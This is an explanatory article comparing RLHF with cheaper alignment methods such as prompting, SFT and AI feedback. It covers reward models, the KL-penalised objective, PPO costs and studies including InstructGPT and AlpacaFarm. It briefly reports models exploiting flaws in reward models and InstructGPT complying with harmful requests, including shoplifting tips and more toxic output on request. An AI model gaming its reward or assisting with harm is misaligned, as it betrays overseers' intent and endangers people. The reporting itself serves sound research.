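# RLHF as the standard for judging cheaper ways to align language models

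## What are prompting, supervised tuning and RLHF, and how do they work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. Developers first train a separate reward model on a large set of these judgements so that it can score answers. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and again for ChatGPT at the end of that year. Most widely used assistants since then have been trained with RLHF or a method derived from it.

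RLHF is the last of several steps, and the earlier ones already produce a usable model. A developer can leave that model as it is and write a careful prompt, or train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and stop there. Both options cost much less than the full sequence, and researchers who propose a cheap method usually report how close its results come to those of a model trained with RLHF. Understanding these comparisons requires knowing what each step needs, what it changes and what it produces.

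### The base model

A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text. Text reaches it as tokens, chunks that are mostly shorter than a word and longer than a letter. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 of them, according to Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. From the tokens so far the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

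$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a distribution over possible actions, and papers on RLHF use the word for the language model itself.

A model of this kind doesn't treat questions differently from other text. In web text, one question often follows another, as in a quiz or an exam paper, so a second question is a good prediction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report real cases in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in French, for a short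 story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, and it returned three more story assignments. When they asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without picking one.

They chose these prompts, though not the outputs, to make the point, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. The knowledge is often in the model, but the output doesn't always take the form of an answer. Lambert shows this with Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. It completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and notes on the 2009 calendar.

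### Prompting

The remedy that takes the fewest resources is prompting, which puts some text $c$ in front of the question $x$. The model then computes the probability of an answer $y$ as $\pi(y \mid c, x)$ instead of $\pi(y \mid x)$. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change.

A good prefix makes the answer the user wants the natural continuation of the document. GPT-3 users would introduce a conversation between a person and a helpful, friendly AI assistant, add a greeting or two, and stop where the assistant's next reply belonged. Another common form lists several questions with their answers, followed by the user's own question. These in-context examples show the model what format and kind of answer to imitate. This is called "few-shot" prompting.

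To produce the prompted baseline for InstructGPT, two of the paper's authors each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best prefixes. The winner was the prefix whose answers got the highest average score from the reward model on a set of validation prompts. This baseline took a couple of hours of work, but the choice among the four candidates relied on a reward model already trained on human judgements. Cheaper methods quite often use part of the more expensive pipeline in this way, and their stated cost does not include it.

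Even after training, an assistant normally receives a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see. Lambert describes it as a way to supply facts such as the date or to patch behaviour. But a prompt can only change the probabilities of continuations that the model can already produce, and it takes up room in every query.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's weights. The model is trained on a set of prompts, each paired with a good answer written by a person or, often today, by a stronger model. Training raises the probability of those answers, so the model answers by default, without a prefix.

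The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$D$ is the dataset, and each item in it pairs a prompt $x$ with an example answer $y$ of length $|y|$ tokens. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probabilities the model computes with them. The logarithm is natural, so if the model gives the example's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.30 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 1 it adds nothing.

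Krishnamurthy gives the same sum for pretraining. Lambert explains that developers keep the pretraining loss for SFT but leave out the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to write responses rather than users' questions. They also lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. Developers also wrap every example in a fixed template, with markers that separate the system prompt, the user's words and the assistant's words. After SFT, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is enough to make the model write an answer.

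For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to roughly 13,000 training prompts. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, while about 1,400 came from customers. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on this data for 16 passes. After the first pass, the loss on held-out examples got worse, which is the usual sign that a model has begun to memorise. But human ratings of its answers kept improving with further passes, so the researchers chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score rather than its loss.

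The SFT loss measures how closely the model predicts the wording of one example answer, but most requests have many good answers that share almost no phrases with that example. A developer who wants to know whether people like the model's answers has to ask them, which is the purpose of collecting preference data.

### Preference data and the reward model

Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person or a model judged better. Judging answers is generally easier than writing them. For example, someone who could not write a good poem about frogs can still say which of two is better.

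The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Because each answer appears in several pairs, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one prompt at once, which also saved compute because the model processed each answer only once.

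A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer exchanged. The old layer gave a probability for every token in the vocabulary; the new one gives a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own weights. The scores have to come from comparisons, and the bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$ and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and after dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$, this becomes

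$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $i \succ j$ means that the judge prefers $i$, and $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Training the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

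$y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset.

If the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the winner is $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If it scores both the same, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the winner 1 point below the loser, the chance drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. When the winner leads by 3 points, the loss is already down to 0.05, so a larger gap can reduce it only slightly.

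Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every answer's score would leave the preferences unchanged, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged 0.

The Bradley–Terry model also gives each response a single score, even when labellers disagree about it. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C, even if some labellers prefer C to A. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Its reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The "human preference" in RLHF is thus a noisy average of judgements by the particular people a company hired, who followed instructions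 the company wrote.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The last stage needs prompts but no new answers from people. It starts from the SFT model and repeats a short loop: draw a prompt, let the model write an answer, score the answer with the reward model, and adjust the weights. The answers are on-policy data, since they come from the very model in training. The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

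Training maximizes $J$, which is averaged over prompts $x$ from the training set and answers $y$ that the current model $\pi_\theta$ samples for them. The first term is the reward. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began. The log ratio is positive when an answer is more likely under the current model than under the reference. Its average over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference but limits how much it can increase the reward.

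This KL penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It was trained on comparisons between answers, mostly from SFT models, and can be badly wrong about text unlike those answers. Without the penalty, the optimiser would sooner or later find text that the reward model overrates and produce a lot of it.

The original pipelines adjust the model's weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Alongside the main model, PPO trains another model, called the value function, to estimate how much reward to expect. When an answer scores above the estimate, PPO raises the probability of its tokens, and when it scores below, PPO lowers it. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion from its value at the time of sampling (20% for InstructGPT), moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.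 InstructGPT's training used 256,000 sampled answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

In the paper, InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with PPO-ptx, a variant that adds one more term to the objective. Plain PPO had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues therefore mixed next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data, weighted by $\gamma$, into the PPO updates, which recovered most of the lost performance. Raising $\beta$ instead worked less well, because it reduced the reward considerably and still left some of the damage.

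### The optimum, worked on two answers

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and it shows what RLHF does to a model when everything goes to plan. Take a single prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The objective is then a sum over all possible answers:

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

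$$J = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1, which in general they do not. Let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be their sum, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting gives $J = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is the reference probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$, normalised.

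Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the worse one a probability of 0.8 and the better one 0.2. Their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| | Worse answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| exp(reward/β) | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| Product | 0.80 | 1.48 |
| Divided by the sum, 2.28 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The probability of the better answer rises from 0.20 to 0.65 but does not reach 1, even though the reward model clearly scores that answer higher. At the optimum, the average reward is 0.65 and the KL divergence is 0.47. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the objective is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.41. A model that stayed with the reference would score 0.20. A model that always gave the better answer would also score 0.20, because the KL penalty would reduce its reward of 1 by 0.80.

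The result depends heavily on $\beta$. The better answer's probability is 0.40 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.93 when $\beta$ is 0.25. A value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling both the rewards and $\beta$ leaves the optimum unchanged. InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 is therefore not comparable with the 0.5 used here.

The formula also explains why SFT comes first, because RLHF multiplies the probability that the reference model already gives each answer. If the better answer had started at one in ten thousand, the same factor of 7.39 would have raised it to only about 7 in ten thousand, too rare for users to notice. Lambert writes that, in practice, effective RLHF needs a strong starting model.

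Computing $\pi^*$ directly is infeasible because $Z$ sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. PPO approximates the optimum by sampling, but it may stop well short or, where the reward model is wrong, reach an optimum that people don't want. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, uses the same formula to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

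### What the stages cost

InstructGPT is the usual reference point for scale, partly because later developers have published much less. Ouyang and colleagues give compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in one day at $10^{15}$ operations a second.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied | Compute, 175B model (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
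| Pretraining (GPT-3) | – | – | 3,640 |
| SFT | about 13,000 | written answers | 4.9 |
| Reward model (6B) | about 33,000 | rankings of 4 to 9 answers | – |
| PPO-ptx | about 31,000 | nothing beyond the prompts | 60 |

PPO thus took about 12 times as much compute as SFT, but less than 2% of what pretraining took. A company that has just paid for pretraining would find this a small addition, while a university group that downloads a finished base model would compare it with SFT and find it large. Some of PPO's compute went to processing pretraining data, because the run mixed in eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, so plain PPO would have taken less.

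These numbers leave out the human labour. The 33,000 prompts for the reward model produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million ranked pairs, minus ties. OpenAI screened its contractors for how well they agreed with the researchers and how they handled sensitive material, then trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To save money, it had only one labeller judge most comparisons. After ChatGPT, the cost of data kept open research groups out of RLHF. Lambert puts the budgets they would have needed at around $100,000 to $1 million.

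PPO also needs more memory than SFT, which keeps only one model on the hardware. PPO as OpenAI ran it kept four: the policy in training, a frozen reference copy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. At the largest size, these have 175 + 175 + 6 + 6 = 362 billion parameters, which take up about 720 gigabytes at two bytes each, not counting the working data that training requires. OpenAI kept the reward model and value function small because a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable in training and would have greatly increased the computation PPO needed.

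The engineering effort is harder to estimate. In SFT the model trains on existing text, while in PPO it generates hundreds of thousands of answers during training, one token at a time. PPO also involves several models passing data to one another, and a fault in any of them can ruin the training run. It has more settings to get right, including $\beta$. For small groups, this engineering work, together with the labelling, has probably been a bigger obstacle than the compute.

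### AI feedback

Labelling is the part that developers have tried hardest to replace. With AI feedback, a language model does the labelling. It receives a prompt, two answers and instructions on what counts as better, and returns a choice. The choice goes into the same Bradley–Terry loss, and the later steps can stay the same. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its assistant Claude and which uses a written list of principles as the instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in general as an extension of the standard pipeline.

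A model labels pairs of responses faster than a person and at a fraction of the price, and it can apply the same instructions to a million pairs. But the reward model will learn from the labelling model's choices, including the mistaken ones, so a person has to check some of them to see whether they match what people actually prefer. Strictly, RLHF means human judgements and a reinforcement learning step, but Lambert notes that people now use the name for several overlapping methods. "Preference training" is the safer term for all of these methods, regardless of the judge or the training algorithm.

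### Measuring one model against another

Preferences are used for evaluation as well as for training. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to that of a fixed opponent, so 50% means a tie. Ouyang and colleagues used the 175B SFT model as the opponent in most of their comparisons because its quality was near the middle of the models they tested. A win rate is almost meaningless unless the opponent is named. The largest InstructGPT, for example, won 85% of its comparisons with plain GPT-3 but 71% with GPT-3 given the contest-winning prefix. The judges in that study were people. Many researchers have since used LLM judges instead, which are language models that score or compare answers. They are quick and cheap but have their own biases.

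A cheap method needs to be compared with a model like this because open-ended answers have no natural unit of quality. A letter of condolence can't be marked correct the way a sum can, and the loss on example answers is no substitute, as the 16 passes of InstructGPT's SFT showed. The base model is a poor comparison, since almost any method that stops it from replying with more questions will beat it. A model that has been through the full RLHF process is more informative. If a prompt or a few thousand examples can match it, the labelling and reinforcement learning added nothing that the judge could detect. If they fall short, the gap estimates how much quality the cheaper method gives up. In the first years after ChatGPT, many papers reported that SFT on small datasets could match such models. Lambert, who has built several open models with preference training, holds that the later literature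 overturned those results. For either conclusion to hold, the two models should start from the same base model, because otherwise the win rate also reflects differences in pretraining.

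## Which experiments made RLHF the standard of comparison?

Four studies from 2020 to 2023 made RLHF the standard of comparison. In each, researchers trained one family of base models with RLHF and asked people whether they preferred the outputs to those from a cheaper method applied to the same base models. OpenAI began with one narrow task.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

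*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used posts from the discussion site Reddit. Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), so the site holds millions of texts paired with a summary by the same writer. The researchers kept 123,169 of these pairs, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. In the SFT stage, they trained GPT-3-style models of up to 13 billion parameters to reproduce the summaries. They took only the models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters through the rest of the pipeline, for which labellers made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries.

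Labellers compared each model's summary with the one the poster had written. The 13-billion-parameter SFT model won 43% of these comparisons. The 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model, a tenth of its size, won 61%, and the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better still. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win about half the time, because labellers couldn't tell its summaries from theirs. The SFT model came fairly close to that rate, but both RLHF models were well above it.

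Some of the gain came from length. The RLHF models had learned to write summaries near the upper limit, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labellers' choices from which system wrote the summary and how the two lengths compared, then set the length difference to zero. This lowered the RLHF models' win rates by about 5 percentage points. The 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time, and length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, labellers gave this RLHF model full marks 45% of the time, against 20% for SFT and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

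The models also did well at summarizing news articles, which their summary training had not included. The larger RLHF model did nearly as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were only about half as long.

An automatic metric would not have shown any of this. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries at the time, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. On the Reddit posts, the RLHF models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the SFT models did. When both summaries in a pair came from an RLHF model, ROUGE scores matched the labellers' preferences about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Measuring the effect of RLHF therefore required human judgments, and most later studies collected them or found a substitute.

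The study's weak point is its supervised baseline. Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries for RLHF, while the SFT data was whatever Reddit users had happened to write. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have had labellers spend similar time writing good summaries to train an SFT model on, but that they could not afford it. A large gap between RLHF and SFT is impressive, but part of it may be due to the labellers' care, which would have helped SFT as well.

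### From one task to general instructions

InstructGPT, two years later, made a more even comparison between SFT and RLHF, because OpenAI also paid its labellers to write the SFT answers. The RLHF models still used more human work, since they were trained with the labellers' rankings as well as the written answers.

Ouyang and colleagues split the data by user account, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training. They also hired a second group of labellers who had not produced any training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

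The results came out as a ladder. Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a good prefix did better, SFT better still, and PPO best. These are the win rates of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT against other models of its own size:

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with the best prefix | 71% (±4) |
| SFT on about 13,000 written answers | 73% (±2) |
| SFT on FLAN (academic tasks) | 78% (±4) |
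| SFT on T0 (academic tasks) | 79% (±4) |

The 73% win rate against SFT matters most for judging cheaper methods, because it comes closest in this study to isolating what the rankings and reinforcement learning added to training on written answers. The comparison is still inexact, because PPO started from a separate SFT model that had made two passes over the written answers instead of 16, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. PPO's win rates against SFT and against the prefixed GPT-3 are also too close to tell apart. That is odd if SFT was clearly the better of the two, though human preferences between pairs of models need not fit a single ranking.

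The best-remembered result is that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a prefix prompting it to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in parameters had, and that developers at the time would gain more by spending on RLHF than on a larger model, at least for the requests that OpenAI's customers sent.

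FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rephrased as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on each, using about a million examples. Both models performed about as well as the prefixed GPT-3 and worse than the SFT model trained on 13,000 written answers. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Supervised tuning can therefore be a strong or a weak baseline, depending on whether its examples resemble the requests in the test.

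OpenAI put little effort into the prompted baseline. It chose one prefix from four candidates in a two-hour contest, then put that prefix in front of every request, whether the user wanted a poem or a bullet-point summary. It did not try several hundred prefixes or choose examples to suit each request. The 71% figure therefore compares RLHF with one hastily written prompt, and a better prompt might have narrowed RLHF's lead.

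The test prompts may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written most of them for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. The ranking stayed the same, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than before.

Labellers also recorded specific faults. On closed tasks, where everything in the answer should come from text in the prompt, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT did so 21% of the time. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often. The 41% and 21% figures compare RLHF with the untuned base model, so they don't show how much SFT alone would have improved the result.

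### What did not improve, and what got worse

Results on automatic tests were more mixed than the labellers' preferences. The table shows some of the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
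| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Winogender entropy, no instruction | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

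TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. SFT hardly changed the share of answers that were both true and informative, while PPO more than doubled it. This is the study's clearest case of RLHF adding something that the written answers had not. But trained classifiers produced the scores in the table. When people rated the answers, Ouyang and colleagues found the improvement small, though statistically significant, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

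InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation. Without that request the two were similarly toxic, and when the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The labellers judged the SFT model the least toxic, but they also liked its continuations least, possibly because the continuations were very short.

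Social bias did not improve either. Winogender measures it with pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic. A model with no preference within the pairs has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lower score means a stronger preference. InstructGPT scored the same as GPT-3. When both were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 0.696 and GPT-3 scored 0.796, so InstructGPT counted as more biased.

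The last four rows show the alignment tax. In the few-shot setting, plain PPO lowered GPT-3's score by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and more than 7 on DROP, both tests of reading comprehension. It also lowered the translation score by a third. PPO-ptx recovered most of these losses without changing the labellers' preferences much, but on DROP without examples it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points that plain PPO had lost. SFT alone scored about as badly there, so that loss is not specific to reinforcement learning.

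OpenAI put helpfulness first in training InstructGPT and left harmful requests for later work, so the model would usually comply with them. One sample output in the paper gives tips on stealing from a grocery store. A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem. Crowdworkers held conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at every turn. For one dataset, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply, which produced about 118,000 comparisons. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. This produced about 44,000 comparisons.

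Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on the dataset for one did much worse than chance on the dataset for the other, presumably because a refusal is safe but unhelpful. A language model trained only for helpfulness was far easier to lead into harmful replies. Training on both datasets produced a model that was still very helpful and much less harmful. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues urge caution about this figure because the test was not adversarial and may not represent real use.

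Anthropic's baseline differs from OpenAI's because its pipeline had no SFT stage on written answers. The pipeline began with context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. The distilled model performed about as well as the base model prompted with example conversations. The study therefore compares RLHF with prompting, and the gap it measured includes any improvement that SFT alone might have produced.

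Bai and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI about the alignment tax. They found severe losses in their smaller models, but at 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF improved zero-shot scores and left few-shot scores unchanged, without any pretraining text mixed in. They call this an "alignment bonus" and warn that studying only small models could mislead. Their results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, which showed losses at 175 billion parameters. The two laboratories used different base models, and their capability tests hardly overlap. The main exception is HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, on which plain PPO lowered GPT-3's few-shot accuracy from 79% to 76%. The safest reading is that the tax depends on the training recipe and the test, so a cheap method should get credit for avoiding it only if the RLHF model in the same comparison lost capability.

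### The same contest on an open model

Neither company released its large models, so outsiders could not rerun these comparisons. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared methods at a scale that a university could afford. It fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 instructions with answers. This SFT model then wrote a pair of answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and 16 crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair, at a total cost of $3,000. Every method had the same starting model and the same preference data, which made this the most controlled of the four comparisons.

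Because labelling is slow, the group also built a simulated version. It replaced the crowdworkers with 13 annotators made from OpenAI's language models with different prompts, and flipped a quarter of their training choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. For each of 805 evaluation instructions, a judge compared the model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO.

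| Model | Win rate, simulated (%) | Win rate, human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | – |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Further SFT on preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | 35.6 | – |
| Reward conditioning | 32.4 | – |
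| text-davinci-001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

For the methods the group trained, the left column shows results with simulated annotators in both training and evaluation, and the right column shows results with human annotators in both. GPT-4, ChatGPT, text-davinci-001 and the LLaMA base model were already trained, so for them only the judge differs between the columns. The human figures have a standard error of about 1.7 points, as expected from 805 comparisons.

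SFT accounted for most of the improvement, raising the base model's human win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO added another 10.8 points. Best-of-n, which uses the reward model to pick among many answers without changing the language model, came second at 50.7%. (The paper gives n as 1,024 in its main results and as 16 in a later table, for what looks like the same run.) PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-n is less than two standard errors of the difference, so the order of these two is not certain.

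Dubois and colleagues did not compare PPO directly with SFT, but the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section allows an estimate. Odds of winning multiply under that model, so we can divide PPO's odds against text-davinci-003 (0.551/0.449 = 1.23) by SFT's (0.443/0.557 = 0.80). This gives PPO odds of 1.54 against SFT, or a win rate of about 61%, compared with InstructGPT's 73% against its SFT baseline. Dubois and colleagues used fewer comparisons and a much smaller model, and RLHF still had an advantage over SFT, though a good deal smaller than InstructGPT's.

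The other SFT results bear on the complaint that the supervised model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had not received an equal share of effort. In this study, a model trained on 52,000 examples did no better than one trained on 10,000. People rated it slightly lower, though Dubois and colleagues doubt that it was really much worse. Continuing SFT on the preferred answer from each pair produced a model that human judges rated 6 points below the one it started from. So neither more examples of the same kind nor imitation of the winning answers could replace the reward model. Better examples might have, but the study did not try them.

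Some of the alternatives did use the reward model but gained less from it. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on the answers that best-of-n selects, and it scored 5 points below best-of-n. Quark sorts answers by reward and trains on the top group, and it ended slightly below SFT in simulation. Reward conditioning, which uses the raw preference pairs instead, did worse still. It tags each answer as preferred or not, then asks for a preferred one at run time. DPO matched PPO in simulation, but people never judged its answers.

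Length complicates these results too. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO (the paper gives the last figure in "tokens", probably by mistake). In the paper's example, the SFT answer lists five causes of stress in one sentence, while the PPO answer explains each cause in its own sentence. Many readers would find the longer answer more useful, but both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges generally preferred longer answers, and the study did not adjust for length as the summarisation study had.

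The same preference for longer answers probably explains the strangest result in the table, that people preferred a 7-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, on AlpacaEval, a closely related benchmark with a slightly different automatic judge, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while the PPO model won 44%.

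### Three things that "compared with RLHF" can mean

Compared with SFT's 44.3%, PPO's 55.1% measures how much PPO added to SFT on the same base model. On its own, the 55.1% shows that a small open model was about as popular as a commercial OpenAI product. Papers on cheaper methods make both kinds of claim, as well as a third that compares the method with a developer's own chat model, and they often describe all three as matching RLHF.

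The narrowest claim is about how a cheaper method compares with RLHF as an algorithm. To test it, a researcher trains the same base model with each method and keeps as much else equal as possible. AlpacaFarm did this by giving the methods the same starting model and preference pairs. Only a design of this kind can show that the reward model or the reinforcement learning caused a difference. But the researcher has to supply the RLHF model, and PPO is hard to run well. In AlpacaFarm, too much PPO training made people like the answers less. A cheaper method can therefore tie with RLHF because the RLHF run was poor. Even a good run with 10,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of what a company can do with a hundred times as many labels.

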